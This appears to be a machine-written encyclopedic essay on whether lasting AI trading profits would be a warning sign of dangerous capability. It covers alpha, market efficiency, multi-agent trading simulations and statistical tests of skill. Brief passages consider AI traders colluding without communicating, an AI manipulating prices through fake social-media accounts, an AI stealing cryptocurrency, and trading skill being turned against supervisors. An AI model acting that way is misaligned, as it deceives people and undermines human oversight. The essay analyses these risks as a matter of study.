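# Consistent market outperformance by AI as a warning sign of dangerous capability

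## The claim that market profits would reveal a dangerous AI

Some people who write about artificial intelligence expect the first sign of a dangerously capable system to be a trader in the financial markets that keeps winning for reasons nobody can find. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in September 2024 that traders would be the first to know of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because an unknown firm would be beating all their good strategies. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work.

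In March 2026 Mollick returned to the subject and argued that a superhuman AI would make money fastest in the financial markets, "almost by definition", so the first lab to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), a machine-written article, quotes him, and Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* reports the same argument. This is consistent with his earlier statement only if traders can tell that somebody is beating them without finding out who it is, which is far from certain.

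The idea that a highly capable AI could make money for investors is older. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) recounts a 2019 event at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted that the company had no plan for making revenue. It had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, but Altman said he meant it. He did not mention trading, but a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, did. *What are the chances that superhuman agents are already...* asks whether somebody might be testing such systems online in secret. It suggests that one place to look is among pseudonymous investors whose returns stayed high "beyond what can be explained by luck or insider knowledge".

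### Why markets look like a good test

Market profit is appealing as a test partly because a trading account ends the year with more money or less, and nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. AI developers have had trouble finding tests with that property. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that standard benchmarks no longer distinguish between models once scores approach 100%, and that asking people to judge the answers brings in their subjective preferences. Google's solution was to have models play strategy games against each other.

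In markets, an AI also faces opponents who have their own money at stake. The company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, it argues that live trading exposes models to real fees and to counterparties "trying to outsmart them". The finance newsletter Capital Gains compares trading with lawn care. Someone who asks an internet forum why their grass keeps dying will get earnest advice, but a market is like a group of neighbours who all mislead one another because only one of them can have the greenest grass.

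Models can also memorise the answers to a fixed exam, since developers train them on enormous collections of text that are likely to include it. Forecasting future events avoids this problem. As Haifeng Xu, a computer scientist who launched a forecasting test called Prophet Arena, says in the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, "You can't memorize tomorrow's news". But a model tested by trading on last year's prices may have already read how the year turned out.

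Prophet Arena draws its questions from a prediction market, an exchange where contracts pay out if a stated event happens, so that prices can be read as probabilities. In one case, a contract paying a dollar if Toronto's football club won sold for 11 cents, which implied an 11% chance. OpenAI's model o3-mini estimated the chance at 30%, which would make the contract worth 30 cents. Toronto won, and the bet returned about nine times the stake. The example shows what an edge over the market would look like, but it is weak evidence that o3-mini had one, because the bet would still pay off about one time in nine if the market's 11% was right.

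Some enthusiasts go much further. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Elon Musk regards predicting the future as the ultimate measure of intelligence. In *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna, Nazari (2025) called markets the ultimate testbed for intelligence because they combine prediction with action under real risk. Susquehanna has an obvious interest in that view. But Nazari also concedes in the talk's summary that markets expose how rarely models generalise when conditions change, which limits what a good run in one set of conditions can prove.

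### What it means to beat the market

An AI trader is a system in which an AI model, not a person, decides what to buy and sell. Its results are usually compared with the benchmark return, which is what a passive investor would have earned in the same market over the same period, for example from an index fund that holds the shares in a published list. Suppose an AI trader runs a fund that earns 14% a year on average while the index earns 10%. Most of that gap of four percentage points may have nothing to do with skill.

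If the fund's holdings tend to move 1.5 times as much as the index, the fund has a beta of 1.5. Anyone can get the same beta by borrowing. If safe government bills pay 4% (the risk-free rate) and an investor can borrow at that rate, the investor can add $50 of debt to $100 of savings and buy $150 of an index fund. In a year when the index rises 10%, the investor earns $13, which is the $15 gain on the shares minus $2 of interest. The investor loses 32% if the index instead falls 20%.

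So the market pays 13% to anybody willing to carry that much risk. Alpha is the return left over after subtracting what the benchmark and known kinds of risk would have paid, and here it comes to a single point:

alpha = 14% − [4% + 1.5 × (10% − 4%)] = 14% − 13% = 1%

The Sharpe ratio approaches the same problem by division. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return, stated per year, where volatility measures how widely the yearly results scatter around their average. If the fund's volatility is 20%, its Sharpe ratio is (14 − 4) / 20 = 0.5. With an index volatility of 12%, the full comparison looks like this:

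| | Average return | Volatility | Beta | Alpha | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 10% | 12% | 1.0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Index fund bought partly with debt | 13% | 18% | 1.5 | 0% | 0.5 |
| The AI trader's fund | 14% | 20% | 1.5 | 1% | 0.5 |

The fund beats the index by four points a year but earns no more per unit of risk. One of those points is alpha, but the fund also has swings of its own on top of those it shares with the market, and in this example the extra risk offsets the alpha. Alpha also depends on which risks the analyst subtracts. If the fund leaned towards small companies, and this earned it one extra point for their risk, no alpha would remain. Even one durable point of alpha would still interest economists, because under the efficient-market hypothesis nobody can expect to earn alpha from information that prices already reflect.

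A spectacular return calls for more suspicion on these grounds. Brown (2026) argues in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* that mathematics limits how fast a portfolio can compound. In the textbook version of that limit, larger bets raise the average gain in proportion to their size, but the drag from volatility grows with the square of their size, so past some point larger bets lower long-run growth. For the index in the table, that point comes when an investor holds about four times their own money in shares (0.06 / 0.12² ≈ 4.2). Borrowing beyond it still makes a sensational single year more likely.

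An AI beating the market is also different from a market pricing in the arrival of AI. The latter happened in February 2026, when an imagined future in which AI agents replace office workers helped push shares down, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). The hedge fund Situational Awareness shows how easily the two can be confused. Goldman (2025), in *As AI bubble warnings mount*, profiled its founder, the former AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among investors betting that AGI is close. The fund also uses AI heavily. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, reports that it was spending on Anthropic's model at a rate of about $18 million a year and still lost 65% in a quarter. Because the fund bet so heavily on the companies building AI, an outsider can't learn much from its gains or that loss about how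 well Claude picks stocks.

### Four steps from profit to danger

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something a system can do that would let it, or a person using it, cause severe harm. Breaking into computer networks is one example, and helping someone make a biological weapon is another. A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do, which developers and governments use to decide on safeguards or release. Most such tests go at the ability directly, for instance by setting a model to attack a practice network. A trading record would be indirect evidence, and reading danger off it takes four steps:

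1. The record reflects skill and not luck.
2. The skill is prediction or strategy, and not speed, low costs or private information.
3. The skill carries over to other domains.
4. What carries over is dangerous.

If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%. That would be far too low for proof, but it could still be adequate for a warning sign if false alarms take little effort to check and missing a real danger would do serious harm.

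Nof1 expected none of the six models in its contest to do well, said that early successes might be chance, and listed the short trial period among the contest's flaws. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, by a newsletter writer who tracks AI start-ups serving hedge funds, calls the results of public experiments so far "indistinguishable from random". But as its title suggests, anyone who finds a strategy that works has good reason to stop publishing, so the public record may lean towards failures.

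The second step is needed because much trading profit has little to do with foresight. A firm with a faster connection can act on a price change before others see it, one with lower fees can profit from trades that would lose money for everyone else, and an insider can trade on a tip. Capital Gains describes a trading signal as generally an indication that another participant is making an error, and one common strategy is to take the other side of large, sloppily placed orders, which takes skill of a rather specific kind. Foresight also doesn't guarantee profit. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders* (2026) looks back at a game in which human players traded with the help of a "crystal ball". On average they broke even, and about one in six went bust. They read the market's direction poorly and were even worse at choosing how much to bet. A long winning record therefore suggests sensible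 bet sizes as well as good predictions, and the profit figure alone isn't enough to separate the two.

How far trading skill carries over to other tasks depends heavily on the kind of AI. *ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes two ways of trading with AI. In one, a firm trains a machine-learning model on past stock prices and buys what the model expects to rise. Quantitative hedge funds do roughly this, and people have done some form of it for a long time. In the other, somebody tells ChatGPT that it is a brilliant portfolio manager and asks what to buy. A price model could earn alpha for a decade without being able to write a sentence, let alone plan a cyberattack. The warning-sign claim therefore applies mainly to general-purpose models, which can also write code and read the news. Even for these models, the meaning of a win depends on the information they were given.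 In Nof1's first season, the models saw only prices and other market numbers, not news, so a win would have been evidence of an aptitude for numerical patterns more than of any understanding of world events.

People who make the claim give the fourth step the least attention. Suppose a general model does forecast events better than the market in many fields. Its forecasts would help both a hospital planning its staffing and someone planning a coup. The forecasting would count as a dangerous capability only if it were good enough, and close enough to action, to let the system or its user do severe harm that they otherwise could not. A trader's skill at outguessing opponents who are trying to mislead it is more worrying, since an AI might also use that skill against the people who supervise it. The profits could add to the danger as well as signal it, because money buys computing power and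 influence.

### Danger without a trading record

A dangerous AI might also exist without producing unusual market returns for anyone. Mollick's argument assumes that markets are the quickest way to make money, but not all writers who have imagined the situation in detail agree. In *The Last Invention of Man*, a story by the physicist Max Tegmark published in Nautilus, a team with a secret superintelligence called Prometheus starts by having it do paid tasks on an online marketplace, at a return of 9% an hour. The team then considers the stock market but decides against it. New rules on derivatives have narrowed the options there, and although Prometheus could easily outperform other investors, the team expects to earn far more by selling its own products.

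*AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (Levine, 2025) describes the generic AI business model as building a superintelligence, asking it how to make money, and then doing that. It suggests that the superintelligence's best idea might be to steal everyone's cryptocurrency. An AI able to do this would have a dangerous capability, but investigators would find it by tracing the stolen coins, since the theft would not show up as market outperformance.

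Someone with a superhuman agent might also hide it. One person who replied to the LessWrong post asked why anyone doing so would give it away by playing games or publishing conspicuous code, when social media bots already hide behind many accounts. The same person hinted that spotting such an agent through its investments would take information that is usually confidential. Or a developer might never let its system trade, out of caution or because customers pay well enough for access. Ordinary-looking markets are therefore reassuring only to the extent that whoever held such a system would have used it to trade on a scale that others could notice.

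## Theory: where trading profits come from

The harder alpha is to earn, the more surprising it would be for an AI trader to keep earning it. Economists usually start from the efficient-market hypothesis when judging how hard that is. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Competition makes this plausible. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that if a signal shows that a share will be worth more later, traders who see the signal will buy, which raises the price until the signal is worth nothing to the next trader.

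Fama sorted the tests of the hypothesis into three forms, according to the information in question:

- The weak form covers past prices. If it holds, nobody can expect alpha from studying price charts.
- The semi-strong form adds everything else that is public, such as earnings announcements.
- The strong form adds what only a few people know, such as a manager's knowledge of an unannounced merger.

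An AI trader that is given only market numbers, as the models in Nof1's first season were, would contradict the weak form if it kept earning alpha. One that earned alpha by reading the news would contradict the semi-strong form. An insider's profits contradict only the strong form. In 1970 Fama found some evidence against the strong form and no important evidence against the other two, but he still called market efficiency "an extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true.

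Fama has since lost interest in the three labels, which he says described kinds of tests rather than markets. In The Joe Walker Podcast's *For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, he prefers to ask who the market is efficient for. It is efficient for the general public but not for insiders, who hold information that will move the price. He thinks a very small fraction of professional investors show signs of knowing something that prices don't already reflect.

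### The joint-hypothesis problem

To find out whether somebody has beaten an efficient market, an economist first has to decide what a fair return would have been. Fama wrote the excess return on a share as

excess return = actual return − expected return given the available information

If a market is efficient with respect to some set of information, no trading rule that uses only that information can beat the expected return on average in the long run. But calculating the expected return requires a theory of how much investors demand for bearing risk. Every test of efficiency therefore also tests that theory, a difficulty economists call the joint-hypothesis problem.

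Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* discusses the Capital Asset Pricing Model, a theory in which a share's expected return depends only on its beta. Researchers have found data that contradict the combination of this theory and market efficiency, but the data don't show which of the two to reject. The same problem arose with the fund in the earlier example. Its one point of alpha disappeared once the analyst also subtracted a reward for the risk of small companies, and the fund's returns can't settle whether that subtraction was right.

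Fama's second *Efficient Capital Markets* review (1991) concluded that precise statements about how efficient markets are would probably remain impossible. Even so, a defender of efficiency can't explain away every profit as a reward for some unnamed risk. Shares that have risen recently tend to keep rising for a short while, which is called momentum, and Fama admitted on The Joe Walker Podcast that it is an embarrassment for the theory. The shares that show momentum change too quickly for it to be a reward for risk. For similar reasons, the profits of an AI trader with high alpha, small swings in returns and constantly changing holdings would be hard to explain as a reward for risk.

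### Why some profit has to remain

Perfectly efficient prices would also remove the incentive to do the research that makes them efficient, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything research could discover, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who simply looked at the price, so everyone would stop paying and prices would not stay efficient. But if nobody did research, prices would reflect none of it, and that wouldn't last either, because the first trader to start again would make money.

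Their way out is a market where prices reveal some of what researchers know but not all of it. In their model a share pays

u = θ + ε

where θ is the part that a trader can learn by paying a research cost c, and ε is the part that nobody can learn in advance. A fraction λ of traders pay and see θ. The others see only the price, though long experience has taught them how prices relate to later payoffs. The supply of shares, x, also varies at random. A high price may therefore mean that the researchers found something good or merely that few shares are for sale, and the uninformed traders can't tell which. What they can work out from the price amounts to

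w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − average x)

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk and σ² is the variance of ε. The last term is noise, and it shrinks as λ grows, because when more traders are informed, their trades move the price further towards what they know.

Each new researcher makes research less profitable for the rest. The price now gives away more of their knowledge, and there are also fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. Traders go on joining until research is worth exactly what it costs. If some but not all of them end up paying, the result is

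share of θ's variance that the price leaves hidden = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Suppose research can explain a fifth of the variation in what the share pays, which makes n equal to 0.25, and that a times c is 0.05. The price then hides about 42% of what the researchers know. If the cost of research halves, it hides only about 21%. The amount of random supply doesn't appear in the formula at all. A noisier market attracts more researchers, and in this model they exactly cancel the extra noise.

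The formula depends on convenient assumptions about how traders value risk and how returns vary, and Grossman and Stiglitz say they could not prove their conjectures in general. But the basic logic doesn't need the formula. It implies that if language models make financial research much cheaper, prices should reflect more of that research, leaving less profit for the next person who runs the same analysis.

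It also matters whether alpha is measured before or after costs. In the model, traders who do research earn more from trading than those who don't, but only enough to cover the cost of the research. Fama regards this as the sensible version of efficiency, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it earns. The hedge fund that was spending on Claude at a rate of $18 million a year would have to earn that back before its investors gained anything. A trader that keeps earning alpha after all its costs must know something its rivals don't, find things out more cheaply, or make money in some other way.

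### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has extended the idea of an efficient price to minds in general. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an estimate as efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict which way it will be wrong. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but it would be strange for a human to expect its guess to be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could reason the same way and correct the guess.

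Yudkowsky calls this epistemic efficiency. His best everyday example is the short-term price of a heavily traded share. Such prices are often badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

Instrumental efficiency is the corresponding idea for actions. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can never think of a better way to achieve the agent's goals. A modern chess program comes close to this relative to a casual player. If the program makes a move that looks foolish, the player should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks. Yudkowsky knows of nothing that is instrumentally efficient relative to humanity as a whole, except in very limited domains such as noughts and crosses.

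Market prices have no instrumental counterpart, because setting a price doesn't involve choosing between plans. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get back a design for a thorium reactor that no engineer could improve. Companies do choose between plans, but they often keep choosing badly. In Arbital's example, a company's share price jumps when it fires its chief executive. Many investors had known for years that the executive was a mistake, but they had no way to profit by correcting it.

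Lasting alpha from forecasting shows that prices in a market are not efficient relative to the trader who earns it. The same prices may still be efficient relative to almost everyone else, and the trader may have no advantage in any other market. Such alpha is also mainly evidence that the trader makes good estimates. A trader can estimate a company's value more accurately than the market price reflects it without being any good at running a company, let alone at carrying out a long plan against people who want to stop it. Trading requires some decisions, such as how much to bet, but these are a small sample of the decisions a dangerous plan would need.

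A commenter on Yudkowsky's page argued that this kind of efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. If so, there may be reason to worry before an AI reaches it. People usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the commenter saw no reason for the safety problem to change in kind once a system becomes smarter in every way. A reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defended the concept as something to expect from enough raw cognitive power. It added that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain can't even play superhuman chess.

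The commenter's point seems right, and it limits what a lack of trading profits can prove. An AI might be able to break into a power company's computers yet be no better than the market at predicting next month's electricity price. To beat the market, it would have to outdo the combined judgement of everyone who trades in it, which is much harder than many harmful tasks.

### How much foresight a 20% return needs

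Some people who write about AI risk think that superintelligence shows the traditional efficient market hypothesis to be false. They argue that a good enough AI could have made far more than 20% a year between 2010 and 2020 by trading a single large company's shares using only public information. Since 20% is more than a fair reward for the risk of holding such a share, they conclude that the price can't have reflected all public information.

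Nobody can run this experiment, but it is possible to work out how much foresight it would take. Suppose the share has a volatility of 25% a year, and that the AI bets for or against it each day in proportion to its forecast. With 252 trading days in a year, the Sharpe ratio before costs is roughly

Sharpe ratio ≈ √(252 × share of daily variance that the forecasts explain)

If the forecasts explain 0.25% of the variance, the Sharpe ratio is about 0.8, which at the share's volatility means a return of about 20% a year above the risk-free rate. These forecasts would get the direction right on only about 51.6% of days. Forecasts that explain 1% of the variance would be right on about 53% of days and earn about 40% a year above the risk-free rate.

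Trading costs take a large part of this profit. If each day's forecast is unrelated to the last, the AI has to trade slightly more than the value of its fund every day. At a cost of 0.05% of the amount traded, it would lose about 14 percentage points a year, leaving the weaker forecaster with 6 and the stronger with 26. A large fund would do worse because its own orders would move prices against it. Every strategy therefore has a limited capacity, meaning the amount of money it can trade before this effect removes the profit.

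So the argument is plausible, although it assumes that public information contains clues the market has missed. Much of a share's daily movement comes from news that nobody could have foreseen, however intelligent they were. But the clues would need to predict only a small part of the movement to be profitable. Fama reports that early studies could predict less than 1% of the variance in individual shares' short-term returns, so little that economists usually went on treating the market as efficient. A trader who could have exploited most of that predictability at low cost would have made a great deal of money.

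A 20% annual return from trading one share would not distinguish a superintelligence from a much more limited system, which could earn as much if it were right on 52 days out of 100 and traded cheaply. Only a much larger Sharpe ratio, or success in many largely unrelated markets, would start to distinguish them.

### Seven sources of profit

Prediction is also just one way to make money by trading. The table gives an example of each main way and what an AI trader's success at it would suggest.

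| Source of profit | Example | Evidence of general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | A trader reads a retailer's public accounts and expects weaker sales than the price implies | Yes, if it works on many unrelated subjects |
| Speed | A computer near the exchange reacts to an announcement a millisecond before the others | No |
| Low costs | A trader who pays 0.01% per trade exploits price gaps of 0.03%, which are useless to a rival who pays 0.05% | No |
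| Private information | A manager buys shares before the company announces a merger | Not in itself, but how an AI got the information could matter a lot |
| Bearing unpopular risk | A fund sells other investors insurance against a crash | No |
| Supplying liquidity | A trader buys from a pension fund that must sell today, then resells at a better price next week | A little, because the trader has to judge why the seller is selling |
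| Moving the price | A trader buys heavily, attracts imitators and sells to them | Possibly, if it works by persuading or deceiving people |

Profits from prediction are the strongest evidence of dangerous capability, but only if the AI can predict more than patterns in share prices. An AI that kept finding mistakes in the prices of wheat, drug company shares and election contracts would be beating different specialists in each market, which would be harder to explain by a narrow trick.

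Private information is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Fama considers it well established that company insiders know things that prices don't fully reflect. An AI might earn an insider's profits by predicting a merger from public flight records, job advertisements and court filings, which would be an impressive feat of prediction. It might also earn them by breaking into a law firm's email, and the ability to do that would be dangerous regardless of the profit.

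Risk-taking can produce the most misleading records. Arbital notes that when somebody makes steady money by selling options with a simple strategy, people suspect them of "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". An option seller, like an insurer, collects small payments in exchange for covering occasional large losses. Suppose an AI trader collects $1 a month and has a 1 in 80 chance each month of having to pay out $100. It loses 25 cents a month on average, but has about a 64% chance of going three years without a payout, which would make its record look perfect.

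Noise traders, who trade on rumours and moods as if they were information, can earn a higher average return than rational investors, according to an economics paper quoted in the LessWrong post *The EMH Aten't Dead*. Their erratic trading makes prices riskier for everyone and discourages rational investors from betting against them. They can earn more because they bear a disproportionate amount of the risk they create. An AI with bad judgement and a taste for risk might beat the market for the same reason, and the joint-hypothesis problem would make the cause hard to identify.

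A trader can move a share price without any foresight about the company. When Walker asked about GameStop, a video-game retailer whose share price soared as people rushed to buy, Fama said on the podcast that enough demand can certainly push a price out of line, particularly for a small company. A trader who could start such a rush and sell early would make a large profit. If an AI did this by running thousands of convincing social media accounts, the method would be alarming even though the profit would be only weak evidence that the AI understood retailing.

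To tell these sources apart, an investigator would want to see what an AI trader bought and sold, when, and on what information.

### Markets with several AI traders

The argument so far assumes one unusual trader in an otherwise ordinary market. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) simulates several AI traders learning in the same market. It uses an artificial market based on data on ten American shares, including IBM and Coca-Cola, and on the holdings of US investors between 1982 and 2021. Prices in this market depend partly on shifts in investors' demand that tend to fade, so a trader who can spot such a shift can predict part of the return.

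The AI traders were small neural networks with no built-in knowledge of markets. In each period, a trader received the share's price and facts about the company, such as its profitability, and chose how to split its wealth between the share and a safe asset. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying different choices and adjusting towards those that had paid best. Gufler and colleagues then tested the traders on fresh simulated data. For comparison, they calculated what perfectly rational traders would earn if they knew exactly how prices form.

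The table shows the AI traders' average return per period in percent, with the rational traders' return in brackets. The whole group's wealth is given as a percentage of the share's total market value.

| Number of traders | Group wealth 1% | Group wealth 5% | Group wealth 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 (4.6) | 1.3 (2.9) | 0.0 (2.2) |
| 2 | 3.5 (4.5) | 1.6 (2.4) | 0.9 (1.8) |
| 5 | 3.3 (4.4) | 0.1 (1.9) | −1.9 (1.2) |

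Even the rational traders earn less as the group gets richer, because their own trading removes the patterns they profit from. The AI traders' returns fall more. A single AI with little money comes fairly close to the rational return, but one with a tenth of the share's value earns nothing, because it doesn't cut its bets enough to allow for its own effect on the price. Two traders with the same total wealth do slightly better than one, but five lose almost 2% per period, when holding only the safe asset would have earned them a small gain.

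Part of the problem is that AI traders interfere with each other's learning. While learning, each makes random trades to see what happens. These trades move the price, and the other traders cannot tell this noise from a real signal. To measure the effect, Gufler and colleagues trained one AI alongside rational traders and another alongside AI traders that were still experimenting, then tested both against the same opponents. With five traders and the largest group wealth, the AI trained alongside rational traders earned 2.8% more per period than the other.

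A second comparison makes the effect look smaller. In the same case, the AI traders earned 3 percentage points less than the rational return. Rival AIs' experiments during training accounted for about 1 point of this gap, and the difficulty of learning a good response to the other AIs, even after they had stopped experimenting, accounted for 2.9. These add up to more than 3 because the AIs also left some patterns unexploited, so a perfect trader could have earned 0.9 points more among them than among other perfect traders. An exceptionally good AI might therefore profit from a market full of mediocre ones.

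The AI traders were also poor at supplying liquidity. When extra shares briefly came up for sale, rational traders bought because they knew the price would recover. The AIs treated the lower price as a sign that demand had weakened, so they bought too little. A general-purpose model that could read about a forced sale in the news might not make this mistake. The exact losses are a poor guide to what a modern language model would earn, because these networks had no language or knowledge of the world, and real firms train mostly on past data instead of experimenting in live markets. But Gufler and colleagues point out that past data contains the effects of earlier trading algorithms, so some of the interference would remain.

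AI traders can also profit by colluding, without forecasting any better. Gufler and colleagues describe work by Dou and colleagues (2023), in which simple learning algorithms with information about a share's value came to collude without communicating. In one version, each algorithm limited its trading as long as it could infer from the price that the others were doing the same. In another, a bias in how the algorithms learned made them all too cautious, which had a similar effect. The high profits came from weak competition, so a regulator would be wrong to take them as a sign of superior forecasting.

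If everyone has the same AI, it won't necessarily help any of them outperform the market. Grossman and Stiglitz found that when nearly all traders hold the same information, they have little reason to trade with one another, so the market becomes thin. Investors also can't all outperform at once, because together they own the whole market and their average return before costs must equal the market's.

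Suppose the market returns 10%, and investors with a tenth of the money use an excellent AI that earns them 13%. The others must then average about 9.7%. If the AI spreads until its users hold nine tenths of the money, they earn only about 10.3%, even if the remaining investors earn just 7%. Once everybody uses it, they all earn 10%, although the AI is as capable as before.

Alpha therefore measures a trader's lead over the rest of the market, and that lead can disappear while the trader's ability keeps growing. As a warning sign, alpha suits Mollick's picture of a lab that keeps its superhuman system secret better than it suits most AI companies, which sell access to their models. The only firm with a powerful forecaster could earn alpha until its rivals caught up. If it rented the same forecaster to every hedge fund, the funds might earn very little alpha from it.

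## Statistics: how long a record must be to show skill

An unskilled trader can have a good year and a skilled one can have a bad year. How long it takes to tell them apart depends mainly on the Sharpe ratio. Suppose a trader's return above the risk-free rate averages m a year, with a volatility of s. Over T years, good and bad luck partly cancel out, so luck typically moves the average by only s/√T, which is called the standard error. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

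t = m / (s/√T) = (m/s) × √T = yearly Sharpe ratio × √T

By convention, a t-statistic of 2 is good evidence of skill, because a trader with none would reach that value by luck only about 2.3% of the time. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 typically takes 16 years to reach it, since 0.5 × √16 = 2, while a trader with a ratio of 2 takes one year. About half of all traders with these ratios would still fall short by then. An investigator who wants an 80% chance of recognising a skilled trader has to wait about twice as long.

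| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Typical time to reach t = 2 | Time for an 80% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 6 months |

Measuring a trader's returns more often hardly reduces the error in an estimate of skill, which shrinks only with more years of data. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) shows that luck moves an unskilled trader's yearly Sharpe ratio just as much whether the analyst uses daily or monthly returns.

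An index fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would also reach t = 2 in 16 years, without anybody choosing shares. A test of skill therefore has to divide alpha by the volatility of the part of the return that doesn't follow the index. The AI trader's fund in the earlier example had one point of alpha and about 8.7% of this volatility, so it would need about 300 years to reach t = 2. The two tests give the same answer for traders who hedge away the market's movements, like those in the examples that follow.

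Showing that a trader is exceptional and not merely competent takes longer still. López de Prado (2017) calculates in *The Sharp Razor* that a trader with a measured Sharpe ratio of 2 needs about eight months of daily returns to show with 95% confidence that the true ratio is above zero, and 2.73 years to show that it is above 1.

All these times hold only if each period's luck is independent of the last. If good months tend to follow good months, luck takes longer to average out. For this reason, Lo (2002) warns in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* against routinely multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to get a yearly one. If the correlation between one month's return and the next is 0.2, and it shrinks by the same factor with each additional month between them, the 16 years become 24. Such correlation can arise when a fund holds assets that rarely trade and updates its estimates of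 their value too slowly.

The rule also assumes stable skill. Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 2 in its first year, but alpha decay halves the ratio every year after that. Its t-statistic rises from 2 to about 2.1 in the second year and then falls, reaching 1.9 after four years. If the Sharpe ratio had started at 1, the t-statistic would never have risen above 1.1.

### The best of many records

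The rule works for a trader whom somebody decided in advance to watch. But people usually notice a trader because the record is already striking, and among enough traders luck will produce a striking record. If 100 traders have no skill and their results are unrelated, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them reaches t = 2. Bailey and colleagues give a formula for the t-statistic to expect from the luckiest of N unskilled traders:

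expected best t ≈ (1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(eN))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. For 100 traders this gives

0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.5

After one year, the luckiest of 100 unskilled traders will typically look better than a trader whose true Sharpe ratio is 2. The expected highest t-statistic among unskilled traders rises slowly with their number, from about 1.6 for 10 to 3.3 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

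Results from real fund data are close to what the formula predicts. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, took 186 American funds from 1984 to 1988, removed each one's alpha and redrew the months at random. The best fund's t-statistic then averaged between 2.7 and 3.1, depending on how many short records they included, compared with 2.7 from the formula.

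Much of this selection happens before outsiders see anything. According to *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010), companies often give new funds some starting money and open them to the public only if the returns are good. A company could do the same cheaply with AI traders by running a thousand versions with different instructions and publishing only the best one's results. Backtests, which simulate a strategy on past prices, cost even less. Bailey and colleagues calculate that anyone who tries more than 45 unrelated strategies on five years of data is almost certain to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 but no real merit.

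Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction for this selection and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Instead of comparing a record with zero, an analyst compares it with what the luckiest unskilled trader would have achieved:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼ × (kurtosis − 1) × SR²)]

SR is the Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for example), n is the number of periods, and SR₀ is the ratio to expect from the luckiest of the N traders or strategies. Skewness is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme results are more common. Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and analysts usually want at least 0.95.

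Suppose an AI trader has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2 over three years. On its own, this record has a t-statistic of 3.5, which is very strong evidence of skill. But if the trader is the best of 100, the comparison is with the luckiest of 100 unskilled traders, who would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 over the same period. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then only 0.82, and the trader would need a record of more than four years at the same Sharpe ratio to reach 0.95.

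The correction depends on knowing the number of attempts, which Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report. Attempts also overlap, since a hundred copies of one model with slightly different instructions may make nearly the same trades. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore counts the effective number of independent attempts instead of the raw total.

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could trade on company news. They logged every variant they tried and used the number of variants to set the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio. In a test of 140 trading days, like theirs, the luckiest of just 100 independent, unskilled strategies would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.4. None of their preregistered strategies survived both trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio. The trading conditions they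 explored, which had produced Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 on earlier data, also failed in the test.

### How likely a pass is to mean skill

Even without any selection, a trader's skill can remain very doubtful after it passes a test if skill is rare. Suppose 1% of AI traders are skilled, and 80% of the skilled ones and 5% of the rest pass a test. Out of 10,000 traders, 80 of the 100 skilled ones pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 unskilled ones. A trader that passes therefore has only about a 14% chance of being skilled (80/575).

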